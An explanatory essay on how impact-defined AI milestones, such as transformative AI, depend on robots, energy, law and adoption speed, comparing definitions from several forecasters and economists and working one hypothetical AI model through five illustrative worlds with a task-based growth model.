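# How AI milestones defined by impact depend on robotics, energy, regulation and adoption speed

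## What it means to define an AI milestone by its impact

An AI milestone is a named point in the development of artificial intelligence. Forecasters try to predict when it will be reached, companies aim for it, and governments write rules that take effect when it is reached. The most familiar is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which most authors understand as an AI system that matches people across the great majority of thinking tasks. Milestones can be defined by capability or by impact. A system reaches a capability-defined milestone when it can perform stated tasks at a stated level, regardless of how it is used. An impact-defined milestone is reached when AI changes the world by a stated amount.

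One example of a capability definition is the framework in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). It divides human thinking into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. Testers would give an AI system and a large sample of adults the same tasks, then work out what share of the people the system outperforms on each faculty. A milestone based on this framework might be scoring above the median adult on all ten. A system could reach that milestone without being used outside a laboratory.

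One way to define an AI milestone by its impact is to use economic growth. METR's *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts*, a briefing from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, mentions a definition based on world economic growth of 10% a year. Someone would have to check the national accounts to see whether a system had met this definition, because no test of the system itself could settle it. The best-known milestone defined by impact is transformative AI, which Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

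People who use the two families of definitions can seem to disagree when they are predicting different things. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because the researcher is predicting when a capability will exist and the economist when its effects will appear in the economy.

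### Why capability and impact come apart

A car's top speed is a property of the car, but how much the car changes life in a town also depends on people paving roads, selling fuel and training mechanics. These are complementary inputs, which must be present alongside a technology before it produces value. On an island with no roads or petrol, the same car would change nothing, although its top speed on a test track would be the same. Institutions matter too, since a government decides who may drive and insurers decide who pays for a crash. Cars worked for decades before people built suburbs and supermarkets around them. This delay between a technology working and people using it widely and productively is called a diffusion lag.

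In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan list several bottlenecks to AI's impact. Companies must develop useful products, train staff to use them and reorganise work around them, and somebody must establish the laws and norms under which firms feel able to adopt AI. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, illustrates their view with the legal profession. Building a new language model is invention, turning it into a better legal research tool is innovation, and diffusion happens only when law firms adopt the tool widely.

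Researchers disagree about how long new AI capabilities will take to affect the world. Kapoor and Narayanan expect decades. Sarma and colleagues are less sure that past lags are a guide, since software reaches users almost instantly through the cloud and a capable enough AI system might speed up its own deployment. Both sides treat a new capability and its effect on the world as separate events, and the argument below relies only on that distinction.

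### Threat models and their prerequisites

The distinction matters a good deal when someone bases a threat model on a milestone. A threat model is a step-by-step account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. A shorter definition on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this discussion, is "a story of how a particular risk" plays out. A prerequisite is a condition that must hold before the scenario in a given threat model can happen.

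In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah divides a threat model into two parts. A development model explains how people come to build AGI, and a risk model explains how AGI then leads to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. He adds that both parts should use the same notion of AGI. If the development model ends with a system that passes every exam, but the risk model begins with an economy that AI already runs, the argument leaves its assumptions about robots, electricity, law and the speed of adoption unsupported.

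*Threat Model Literature Review* examines one account that consists of a chain of conditional claims, ending with AI permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity. The review says this format makes it easier to estimate probabilities and find disagreements. It also faults the account for having no development model, which means the account doesn't explain how the dangerous system came to exist.

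### The argument

Let m stand for a particular AI model and w for the outside conditions: how many robots there are, how much electricity is available, what the law permits, and how quickly organisations change the way they work.

1. Whether a model passes a capability test depends on the model alone. Write this as C(m), which equals 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
2. Whether a model passes an impact test depends on the model and on the world. Write this as I(m, w).
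3. For some models there are two realistic worlds, w₁ and w₂, such that I(m, w₁) = 1 and I(m, w₂) = 0. The same model passes in one and fails in the other.
4. So for these models, complete knowledge of m would not tell anyone whether the impact milestone has arrived.
5. A threat model that has I(m, w) = 1 as its prerequisite can come about only in worlds where that condition holds.
6. Such a threat model therefore contains claims about w as well as claims about m, whether or not its author states them.

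Part of the threat model's content concerns things like power stations and statutes, which a phrase such as "once we have transformative AI" obscures. This does not make any threat model false, or even improbable, since w may be entirely favourable.

The same model could reach a milestone defined by impact in one realistic world and miss it in another. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets AI systems run large-scale experiments on people. They think society should not and will not, in which case no amount of capability would let AI do the researcher's whole job. Identical surveillance software could also have very different effects in two countries. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) observes that widespread AI surveillance is already possible given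 enough money, and that whether it irreversibly strengthens authoritarian governments depends more on politics than on technology.

A strong enough model might change the world it starts in, for example by designing the missing robots or persuading a regulator. If m can reach the milestone from every realistic starting world, then I(m, w) equals 1 for all of them, and the milestone depends in practice on m alone. This may be true of some models, but it is also a claim about w, that no realistic starting world is bad enough to stop the model, and anyone who relies on it should say so. Ajeya Cotra makes this claim for one part of the economy in the newsletter *Planned Obsolescence* (2026). She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would hold up adoption inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the raw capabilities exist, because the industry is lightly regulated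 and is already trying to automate its own research.

The notation also shows what a forecast of an impact milestone consists of. For a given model,

Pr(milestone | m) = Σ Pr(w | m) × I(m, w),

where the sum runs over all the worlds that might obtain. The forecaster has to put a probability on each world, and the probability is conditional on m because the world reacts to the model.

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) split their milestone into ten steps, estimated the chance of each given the steps before it, and multiplied the estimates. Three of the steps concern the AI and its running cost: inventing the algorithms (60%), getting systems to learn faster than humans (40%), and bringing the cost below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human worker (16%). Together these come to just under 4%. The other seven are cheap, good robots (60%),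 a massive increase in chips and power (46%), and avoiding derailment by regulation (70%), AI-caused delay (90%), war (70%), pandemics (90%) and depressions (95%). These seven multiply to about 10%, so on these estimates the milestone would have only about a one in ten chance even if the first three steps were certain.

The individual numbers are personal judgements from June 2023, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer. The two groups also overlap somewhat, since running costs depend on computer hardware as well as on the model. Still, the exercise makes the outside conditions explicit. It also assumes that progress toward AGI affects those conditions, so the two forecasters put the risks of war and heavy regulation higher than they would otherwise.

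The essay contest they were entering had defined AGI as AI that can be trained, quickly and affordably, to do nearly all valuable tasks at about human cost. Although that sounds like a capability, they took it to require deployment at scale because of the threat models they thought the judges had in mind. Cost and scale hardly matter if the worry is a single extraordinary feat, such as designing a virus that kills everyone, because it need happen only once. But deployment is essential if the worry is that AI will displace people by doing ordinary work in bulk.

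### A difference of degree

C(m) is a simplification, because capability tests also assume something about the world. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge this. They recommend testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, and note that the intelligence testers attribute to a model then depends on its harness, the software around it that supplies instructions and tools. They compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. A test of memory for historical events becomes a test of web searching if the system can go online. Speed, which they also want testers to measure, depends partly on hardware and the network.

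A milestone defined by comparing AI with people has to specify the tasks and the people. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, find that many definitions specify neither. The definition should also state a budget, because a model may solve a problem with a thousand dollars of computing and fail with one dollar.

So it would be more exact to write C(m, e), where e is the test conditions. This still differs from I(m, w), but the difference is one of degree. A tester chooses e and can describe it in a page or two so that another laboratory can repeat the test. No one can choose or recreate w, which includes elections, wars and the price of copper.

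Some definitions fall between capability and impact, and readers disagree about where. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sarma and colleagues read this kind of wording as describing measurable task performance, while Morris and colleagues worry that economic value implies deployment. Kapoor and Narayanan go furthest and call outperforming humans at most such work "a property of the state of the world", so looking for it by testing a system in a laboratory is a category error.

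Small changes of wording can move a definition a long way along this scale. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, defines its subject as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing humans in at least half of economically useful work. Changing "replacing" to "able to replace" and dropping the clause about society would remove most of w. Morris and colleagues recommend this kind of change. They argue that a definition of AGI should rest on the potential to substitute for labour, not on actual substitution, because requiring deployment brings in legal and social hurdles unrelated to the technology.

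### Why anyone uses impact definitions

One reason to include w in a definition, despite the trouble it causes, is that many people care most about impact. When Karnofsky introduced the concept of transformative AI, he was explaining the priorities of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how many people a development would affect and how deeply. A definition by impact relates directly to that question. Scores on cognitive tests bear on it only through a theory of how test performance carries over into the world, and Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to establish much of that link.

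The other main reason to define a milestone by impact is that the definition doesn't assume what kind of AI will matter. *Can transformative AI shape a new age for our civilization?* (2024) distinguishes transformative AI on this basis from terms such as AGI, which build in assumptions about what an advanced system must be like. A system might speed up a few important sciences, or sharply cut the labour needed for surveillance, but be mediocre at everything else, and Karnofsky wanted the definition to allow for such cases. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone cite the precedent of nuclear weapons, which have a narrow range of uses but transformed warfare and international relations. Anyone watching only for human-like generality would miss an AI system that was similarly narrow and transformative.

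Cotra goes further and welcomes the dependence on deployment, calling it "a feature rather than a bug" of her preferred milestone, a self-sufficient AI population. Such a population would have enough chips, robots and power plants to keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died tomorrow. The milestone is appealing partly because forecasters who agree about capabilities may discover that they disagree sharply about whether companies would hand over the physical work. It also relates to a specific threat model, since AI systems that killed everyone before they could maintain their own power supply would also destroy themselves.

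Defining milestones by impact is a problem for anyone who needs to act early. Kapoor and Narayanan, who care mainly about impact, still judge such definitions useless for practical purposes because they give no way to anticipate how diffusion will turn out. In their view, people can tell only in retrospect that a system was transformative. Sarma and colleagues would choose the kind of milestone according to the decision being made. Labour and education policy can wait for economic effects to appear, but safety measures should be based on capabilities, since a dangerous capability can do harm long before it is widely used.

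The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) advises anyone who predicts that AI will change everything at some point to say as specifically as possible which milestone will trigger the change, and why. If the milestone is defined by its impact, much of the explanation will concern w.

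## How definitions of transformative AI treat the outside world

Most authors who define transformative AI start from Karnofsky's comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions and then adjust it. These adjustments determine how much of w, the outside conditions, a forecaster still has to predict. An author can take robots, electricity, law and adoption as they actually turn out to be, or replace one of them with an assumption, for example that every firm that would profit from an AI system is already using it.

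### Karnofsky's two definitions

Karnofsky's 2016 post on the term gives a rough definition, based on that comparison, and a detailed one. The rough definition doesn't specify any outside conditions, so a copper shortage or an adverse court ruling could delay the milestone for years even if the AI stayed the same.

A system meets the detailed definition if it fits any one of three descriptions, which concern jobs, science, and AI-based technologies such as autonomous weapons. The jobs description covers AI "capable of" the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of world wages. The AI must do these tasks without human help and at roughly the cost of employing people. Law and adoption don't affect whether a system fits this description, since it could qualify even if every government banned it. Energy does matter, because expensive electricity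 could push the running cost above a wage. Robotics matters too, at least when the measure is the number of jobs, because so many people farm, build, cook and clean. A system without a body would have a better chance of qualifying by share of wages, where office work in rich countries counts for more.

*The Economics of Transformative AI*, a 2024 draft by the economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, explains why the list of tasks needs a date. It discusses a rival test from the investor Vinod Khosla, who proposed AI that can do 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs. But people change what they do as machines take over work, and the three economists think we have probably already automated more than 80% of the tasks people performed in 1800. Tying the list to 2016 keeps the test fixed, but the list becomes outdated. A machine able to do every job of 2016 might arrive when most people have moved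 on to other work.

The other two descriptions still depend on how events turn out. AI scientists count only if the technology they could develop unaided "ultimately becomes widely credited" as the main driver of a great transition. If one system worked out a cheap source of energy and an equally able one designed drugs that regulators never approved, only the first would qualify, though nobody could have told them apart on the day they were switched on. Surveillance and weapons likewise have to become the main driver of a transition. Karnofsky says that whether a leap in surveillance would count depends on how it played out.

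Karnofsky also says that neither definition strictly implies the other. A system that could do most jobs but was banned would meet the detailed definition but would not set off the new industrial revolution that the rough definition requires. AI that was useful only as a partner to human scientists might help them set off such a revolution, and so meet the rough definition, without fitting any of the detailed definition's three descriptions. Karnofsky thinks that whatever meets the detailed definition would "quite likely" meet the rough one, which is a forecast about the outside world. His estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years uses the detailed definition, so quoting it as the chance of a new industrial revolution leaves out that forecast.

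Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, complained that most readers imagined something far too small, and charted six measures of human wellbeing and power across recorded history to show the size of change intended. A footnote adds that the impact need not have happened by the forecast date, as long as developments in AI have more or less "locked in" that it will. Muehlhauser compares this to 1810, when the effects of the industrial revolution may have been practically guaranteed although most of them lay ahead. This removes the diffusion lag from the date, but it requires the much bolder claim that nothing still to come in law, energy or politics could prevent the change, which people in 1810 probably could not have checked.

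### Transformative potential

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone include the word "potential" in their definition because nobody can be sure beforehand what a given type of system will lead to. They distinguish three levels. Narrowly transformative AI could bring practically irreversible change to one domain, such as warfare or education. Transformative AI could bring it to most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI could bring change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A change is practically irreversible if no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available.

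A claim about potential is a claim about what would happen in some possible world, and the definition leaves open which worlds count. Let W be the set of worlds that a forecaster treats as possible. Then

- m has transformative potential if I(m, w) = 1 for at least one w in W;
- m has locked in its impact, in Muehlhauser's sense, if I(m, w) = 1 for every w in W.

The more worlds W includes, the easier it is to pass the test of potential and the harder it is to pass the test of lock-in. If W includes a world where every police force buys the best available cameras and software, existing AI already has narrow potential. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone say that wider use of current AI could be narrowly transformative. A forecaster who includes only worlds very like ours would deny that existing AI has this potential, even while agreeing about what the software can do.

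### Cotra's deployment assumption

Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, defines transformative software by analogy with a past acceleration in growth. World output grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. Cotra counts software as transformative if it causes another tenfold acceleration, which today would mean going from 2–3% a year to 20–30%. At 20% a year, the world economy would double in under four years. Others use "transformative" for much smaller effects. In the "extreme change" scenario of Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32% higher by 2030.

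Cotra's definition requires software good enough to produce the growth if people used it everywhere it would be profitable, whether or not the growth actually occurs. A clause like this, which supposes a certain amount of use, is a deployment assumption. Readers can easily take it to mean that the definition doesn't depend on the outside world at all.

It removes only part of it. Take some task and let h be the cost of paying a person to do an hour's worth of it. Let r be the cost of any robot that the AI would need for the same work, e the cost of computing and electricity, and l the cost of obeying the law, including insurance. Using AI is profitable when

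r + e + l < h.

The deployment assumption is that AI immediately takes over every task that satisfies this inequality, however slowly managers would really adopt it. But r, e, l and h keep their real-world values.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person packs boxes for $25 an hour and that an AI model could do the job with a robot arm for $22: $12 for the arm, $6 for computing and electricity, and $4 for legal compliance. Cotra's definition would count the job as automated even if the warehouse owner had not adopted the system. The hourly total would rise to $34 if robot arms cost twice as much, to $26 if computing and electricity cost $10, or to $34.50 if a law requiring one human supervisor for every two arms added $12.50. In each of these three cases, the definition leaves the job with the person, although the model packs boxes just as well. Across enough of the economy, such differences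 could mean that the same model produces 25% growth in one world and 5% in another. Cotra's definition therefore removes the effect of slow adoption but still depends on robot prices, energy prices and law, because they determine what is profitable.

The word "profitable" also needs a more detailed definition than it usually gets. If a law bans some use of AI, a forecaster might count that use as unprofitable because of the penalties, or ignore the ban and count it as profitable. The definition also needs to specify which prices apply. At today's price for robot arms, AI might be the cheaper option for fifty million jobs when the world has only a million arms. If every firm tried to buy one, the price would rise until most of them gave up. Whether a model meets the milestone could therefore depend on whether "profitable" refers to current prices or to prices after such a rise in demand. And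 if the one-off expense of retraining staff and rebuilding workflows counts as a cost, a definition meant to exclude slow adaptation would still partly depend on it.

In practice Cotra forecast a more concrete proxy. When Daniel Filan pointed out in an interview that the definition doesn't specify what the program does, Cotra agreed that it lacks concreteness and described the proxy as a single trained model that, with many copies running everywhere, would double the economy within a couple of years if someone "dropped it into the world today". That phrase sets w to the present, including today's stock of robots and power stations. Cotra's yardstick for such a model was a virtual worker able to do what a person can do remotely, about as well, as cheaply and as fast, and Cotra believed this would be enough for tenfold growth. That may be right, but it is a claim about the whole economy, and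 it would be wrong if physical tasks turned out to be weak links, which hold back output however fast everything else improves.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) makes a stronger assumption. It defines transformative AI as algorithms that let unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than people "and thereby, if implemented, fully automate human labor". This definition assumes the machines are in use whether or not anyone profits, so the price of electricity cannot affect whether an AI counts as transformative. Robots matter more than they do for Cotra's virtual worker, because physical tasks such as roofing and surgery are economically valuable. The paper does list energy supply, grid quality and cooling among its concerns, but as factors that could slow the growth of AI capabilities and so delay the milestone.

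### Davidson's "readily" and "automate"

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tried to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that can do a fifth of human cognitive work to AI that can do all of it. One possible measure was economic growth, such as a rise from 5% a year to 30%, which anyone can look up. But growth figures might barely show the change in AI, or show it much later, because bottlenecks elsewhere could hold back GDP even while AI capabilities grew explosively.

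He measured progress by the share of cognitive tasks that AI can "readily" perform, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. AI can readily perform a task if two conditions hold:

1. Organisations would profit from making the changes to engineering and workflow that the task requires.
2. They could finish those changes within a year if they made it one of their priorities.

Like Cotra's clause, Davidson's definition disregards whether anyone actually adopts the AI. Scheduling that a hospital could profitably hand to AI after a month's work counts, even if the hospital keeps its paper diary for another decade. The one-year limit excludes tasks that would require more than a year of rebuilding the workplace, however large the eventual profit. The definition is less clear about legal delays. If an airline could install the software in a month but would wait three years for a safety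 certificate, whether the task counts depends on whether certification is a workflow adjustment, which Davidson's wording doesn't settle.

Restricting the scale to cognitive tasks keeps most of robotics out. Davidson counts as cognitive any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does, so even a plumber's work includes some cognitive tasks, such as interpreting what the plumber sees. Robotics can still matter through the first condition, because there may be little profit in automating that interpretation while a plumber still has to be there to do the physical work.

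AI can "readily automate" a task, rather than just readily perform it, only if there is also enough computing capacity to run copies of the AI in place of everyone who does the task now. If 500 million people do some kind of work and the world's chips can run the equivalent of 50 million of them, AI can readily perform all of that work but readily automate only a tenth of it. Reaching this milestone therefore requires enough chips and electricity, so of all these definitions, this one depends most directly on the physical scale of the AI industry.

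Davidson also expresses the scale in dollars. World GDP is about $100 trillion and roughly half of it pays for labour, so AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year, again supposing that firms deploy it wherever they would profit and could adjust within a year. He then uses the size of the AI market to estimate what AI could already do. The market was worth $10–100 billion at the time, whereas automating even 1% of tasks ought to add about $500 billion a year, and he takes this as a sign that AI could readily automate less than 1% of tasks. This inference is shakier, because by his own definition AI could be ready to automate 5% of tasks while hardly anyone bought it. Low sales are some evidence of low capability, since firms have a reason to buy AI that would increase their profits, but slow adoption would also keep sales low.

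Davidson's simulation predicts economic milestones, not traits such as skill at deception, and leaves out the lag between developing an AI system and deploying it. It gives a median of about three years from 20% to 100%. Davidson then adjusted the results by eye to allow for what the model omits. The median stayed at three years, but the 90th percentile rose from 12.5 years to 20. The adjustment also allowed for sudden jumps in progress, which would shorten the period, and the 10th percentile fell from 0.8 years to 0.3. Even with lags left out of the definition, deployment affects the date, because using AI systems along the way brings later capabilities sooner. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, going from 20% to 100% takes about 12 years if AI does none of the work along the way, and about five if it gradually takes over research and other parts of the economy.

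### A test based on productivity

Economists have mostly returned to defining transformative AI by its outcomes. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines it as AI that increases the growth of total factor productivity "by at least 3 to 5 times the historical averages". The growth can come from any source, including new products, a sudden abundance of cognitive labour, or new kinds of organisation.

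Total factor productivity, as RAND explains it, is the growth left over after accounting for extra hours of work and extra capital. In the usual formula,

g_Y = g_A + α g_K + (1 − α) g_L,

where g_Y is the growth of output, g_K and g_L are the growth of capital and labour, α is capital's share of income, and g_A is total factor productivity growth. If companies built ten times as many robots, each no better than the last, the extra output would appear under g_K. It would help to meet Cotra's definition and do nothing for this one.

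The bar is also much lower. If g_A has historically averaged roughly 1% a year, it would have to reach 3–5%. Firms tend to add capital as productivity rises, so in the standard growth model output per worker ends up growing at g_A / (1 − α), or 4.5–7.5% a year if capital's share, α, is a third. Such growth would astonish most economists but is still far short of 20%. The phrase "by 3 to 5 times" is also ambiguous, since increasing something by three times can mean tripling it or adding three times the original. And "at least 3 to 5" gives a range, but a test needs a single number. The 2024 draft had no such threshold. The three economists thought then that no single point on any indicator would mark a sharp boundary, and suggested tracking many indicators together, including robots' abilities and the price of electricity.

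A productivity test doesn't specify any of the four outside conditions (robotics, energy, regulation and adoption speed), and it also requires working out what caused the growth. Syverson (2026) finds that US productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, faster than in the 2010s. That is well short of a threefold rise, but it is already hard to tell how much of it is due to AI. Syverson thinks AI may be part of the explanation but doubts that it was the only initial cause, because the acceleration began when AI investment was still small, and because Americans had started changing jobs and founding businesses at a higher rate during the pandemic. Outside conditions can therefore produce growth that looks like the milestone, as well as prevent AI from reaching it.

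Official statistics might also miss the effects of transformative AI. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, summarise work by Coyle and Poquiz, who argue that GDP systematically overlooks free digital goods and improvements in personalised services. If they are right, a change in how a statistics office measures GDP could determine whether AI counts as transformative.

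That introduction opens a volume of conference papers, and for the conference the same three economists described transformative AI by its capabilities. They told contributors to assume that it already exists and gave as one example the "country of geniuses in a data center" imagined by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. This means millions of systems at or above the level of the best human minds, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. One contributor, Ben Jones, argues that the need for physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would delay the effects of even unlimited AI intelligence. If Jones is right, such systems could exist while productivity growth only doubled, which would meet the conference's description of transformative AI but not the research agenda's definition.

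### Surveys that ask about feasibility

Katja Grace and colleagues, who have surveyed AI researchers repeatedly, tried to exclude adoption entirely from their definition of high-level machine intelligence. They first used the term in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), adapting an older survey's definition to capture what people loosely call human-level AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) defines the milestone as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are to ignore aspects of tasks in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury. The definition ends with the italicized instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

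The instruction excludes adoption delays from the forecast. On the most natural reading it also excludes legal barriers, though a respondent who takes it literally could wonder whether an illegal use is feasible. Energy still matters, because a machine that does the work better but costs more to run than a worker's wage does not count. Robotics matters too, because a machine that can do every task must be able to lay bricks, so slow progress in robotics delays the milestone directly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which covers a different group of forecasters using the same definition, describes it as "seemingly including robotics".

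Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave, in aggregate, a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, the dates were 2029 and 2060. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still regarded this survey as the most recent large survey of experts, so the figures predate nearly three years of rapid progress. The forecasters described by Epoch AI expected the milestone sooner, half of them by 2030, but they were mostly early in their careers and unusually worried about AI risk.

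The 2023 survey also asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, and the 50% date was 2116. Sarma and colleagues say this date is later because full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. The survey's wording doesn't support this, since an occupation can be automatable without anyone automating it. An occupation is also a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to name an occupation they could not do. The 69-year gap between the two answers therefore looks like an effect of how the question was framed, or a sign that many respondents considered adoption despite being told not to. It would be a mistake to treat the gap as an expert estimate of the diffusion lag.

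The table compares the definitions. "Open" means that the definition uses the condition as it is in the world, so a change in that condition alone could change whether the same model qualifies.

| Definition | Robotics | Energy | Regulation | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, rough definition | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Karnofsky, jobs description | Needed for the physical tasks of 2016 | Open, through running costs | Set aside | Set aside |
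| Karnofsky, science and AI-based technology | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone | Depends on which worlds count as possible | Same | Same | Same |
| Cotra | Open, through prices | Open, through prices | Open, through costs and bans | Fixed: all profitable use happens |
| *The Economics of p(doom)* | Needed for every physical task | Set aside | Set aside | Fixed: full use |
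| Davidson, "readily perform" | Mostly excluded, since only cognitive tasks count | Open, through running costs | Open, through profitability | Fixed: firms could adjust within a year |
| Davidson, "readily automate" | Mostly excluded, since only cognitive tasks count | Must be enough to run all the copies | Open, through profitability | Fixed: firms could adjust within a year |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, productivity test | Open | Open | Open | Open |
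| Grace and colleagues, high-level machine intelligence | Part of the machine being forecast | Open, through "more cheaply" | Set aside, on the natural reading | Set aside |

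## One model in five worlds, worked through a growth model

Forecasting a milestone based on economic growth requires calculating how much growth a given AI model would cause in a given world. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) provides a way to do this. The figures below come from the March 2026 draft, which the two Stanford economists label preliminary.

In their model, a country's output depends on a long list of tasks, all of them essential. A farm has to till the soil, plant the seed and bring in the harvest, and extra tilling can't make up for a crop that nobody harvests. People or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Total output Y follows from

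Y^((σ−1)/σ) = Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ),

where Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done and αᵢ is the weight of that task. The elasticity of substitution, σ, says how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below one, which makes the exponent negative. A very large Yᵢ then contributes almost nothing to the sum, and an infinite one contributes zero. The terms for the other tasks remain, so output stays finite however much of task i the economy can produce. These remaining tasks are the weak links.

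### Why unlimited software would add only about 2%

Suppose AI makes some group of tasks free and unlimited, while the people and machines doing everything else carry on as before. Let s be the share of output previously spent on those tasks.

1. In a competitive market, a group's share of spending equals its share of the sum on the right-hand side. The tasks that AI takes over therefore account for a fraction s of the sum, and the rest account for 1 − s.
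2. Once the first group is unlimited, its terms drop to zero. The sum shrinks to 1 − s times its old value.
3. The sum equals Y raised to the power (σ−1)/σ. Undoing that power gives the ratio of new output to old:

Y_new / Y_old = (1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1)).

When σ = 0.5, this is 1/(1 − s), and the arithmetic is the same as for a journey in stages. If a 100-minute trip consists of 95 minutes on a train and a 5-minute walk, even an instantaneous train would leave the 5-minute walk, so a traveller could make the trip at most 20 times as often.

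Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. If σ is 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%, which is the figure Jones and Tonetti give. They prefer a σ of 0.3, which makes weak links more restrictive and reduces the gain to just under 1%. They also consider AI that does half of all paid work, roughly the cognitive half in their treatment, at no cost and without limit. Wages are about two-thirds of GDP, so this work's share of GDP, s, is a third. Output then rises by 50% if σ is 0.5 and by 18% if σ is 0.3.

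These results depend heavily on σ, which is hard to measure. Jones and Tonetti infer it from estimates of how easily capital substitutes for labour across the whole economy. Those estimates are almost always below one, and the true σ should be lower still, because the economy-wide figure also reflects firms moving whole tasks from people to machines. One survey of the literature puts the average estimate at 0.3, and more recent studies range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti also cite the share of income that goes to computers, which rose to about 4.3% during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share on it as it became cheaper.

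### The five worlds

This example uses invented numbers for illustration and is not a forecast. It assumes an AI model that can do tasks worth 95% of output, provided it has a robot body for those that need one. The milestone is growth of 20% a year, the bottom of the range in Cotra's definition, and σ is 0.5. The five worlds have the same model m and differ only in the outside conditions w.

In the first world, robots are good, power is ample, the law lets AI do any job, and firms take ten years to adopt it fully. AI frees tasks worth 95% of output, so s = 0.95 and output rises 20-fold. Spread evenly over ten years, that is growth of about 35% a year, so the model passes easily.

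Each of the other worlds changes one condition:

- In the second, there are no capable robots. The physical tasks, worth 45% of output, stay with people, so s falls to 0.5. Output doubles in ten years, which is 7% a year.
- In the third, there is only enough electricity to run AI on half the tasks it could do. This makes s 0.475, and growth is again about 7%.
- In the fourth, the law reserves tasks worth 20% of output for people, perhaps in medicine, courts and schools. With s at 0.75, output rises fourfold, or 15% a year.
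- In the fifth, everything is as favourable as in the first world except that adoption takes forty years. Output still rises 20-fold in the end, but growth averages only 8% a year.

The same model therefore passes in one world and fails in four. The table also shows the growth rates under two other assumptions, which the next part explains.

| World | s | Output rises by a factor of | Growth a year | Growth if σ = 0.3 | Growth if freed workers move (σ = 0.5) |
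|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable conditions | 0.95 | 20 | 35% | 14% | 82% |
| No capable robots | 0.5 | 2 | 7% | 3% | 15% |
| Power for half the tasks | 0.475 | 1.9 | 7% | 3% | 14% |
| Law reserves 20% of output | 0.75 | 4 | 15% | 6% | 32% |
| Forty-year adoption | 0.95 | 20 | 8% | 3% | 16% |

Growth of 20% a year for ten years multiplies output by about 6.2, which requires AI to take over tasks worth about 84% of output. The model can do tasks worth 95%, which leaves only a small margin. It fails if outside conditions block tasks worth more than about 11% of output. It also fails if adoption takes longer than about 16 years, even if AI eventually takes over all 95%.

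The margin is thin because the last few tasks to be automated matter most. Raising the automated share of output from 90% to 95% doubles the gain in output from 10-fold to 20-fold. Going from zero to 50% also doubles output, but requires ten times as much additional automation. A forecaster could be roughly right about what AI can do and how much of that can be put to use, and still be badly wrong about growth.

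If two unfavourable conditions combine, with no robots and adoption taking forty years, AI would add about 1.7% a year to growth. That would be a large economic success by ordinary standards, but people living through it would not compare it to the industrial revolution.

Whether the model reaches the milestone also depends on the definition. In the forty-year world, it fails a test based on actual growth but could meet Cotra's definition, which disregards slow adoption.

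### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that AI does its tasks at no cost and in unlimited amounts. This exaggerates the gains, because real systems need chips, electricity and often supervision. The electricity case understates the gains, because it leaves half the tasks without any power. A sensible operator with too little power would spread it over many tasks, since each neglected task limits total output.

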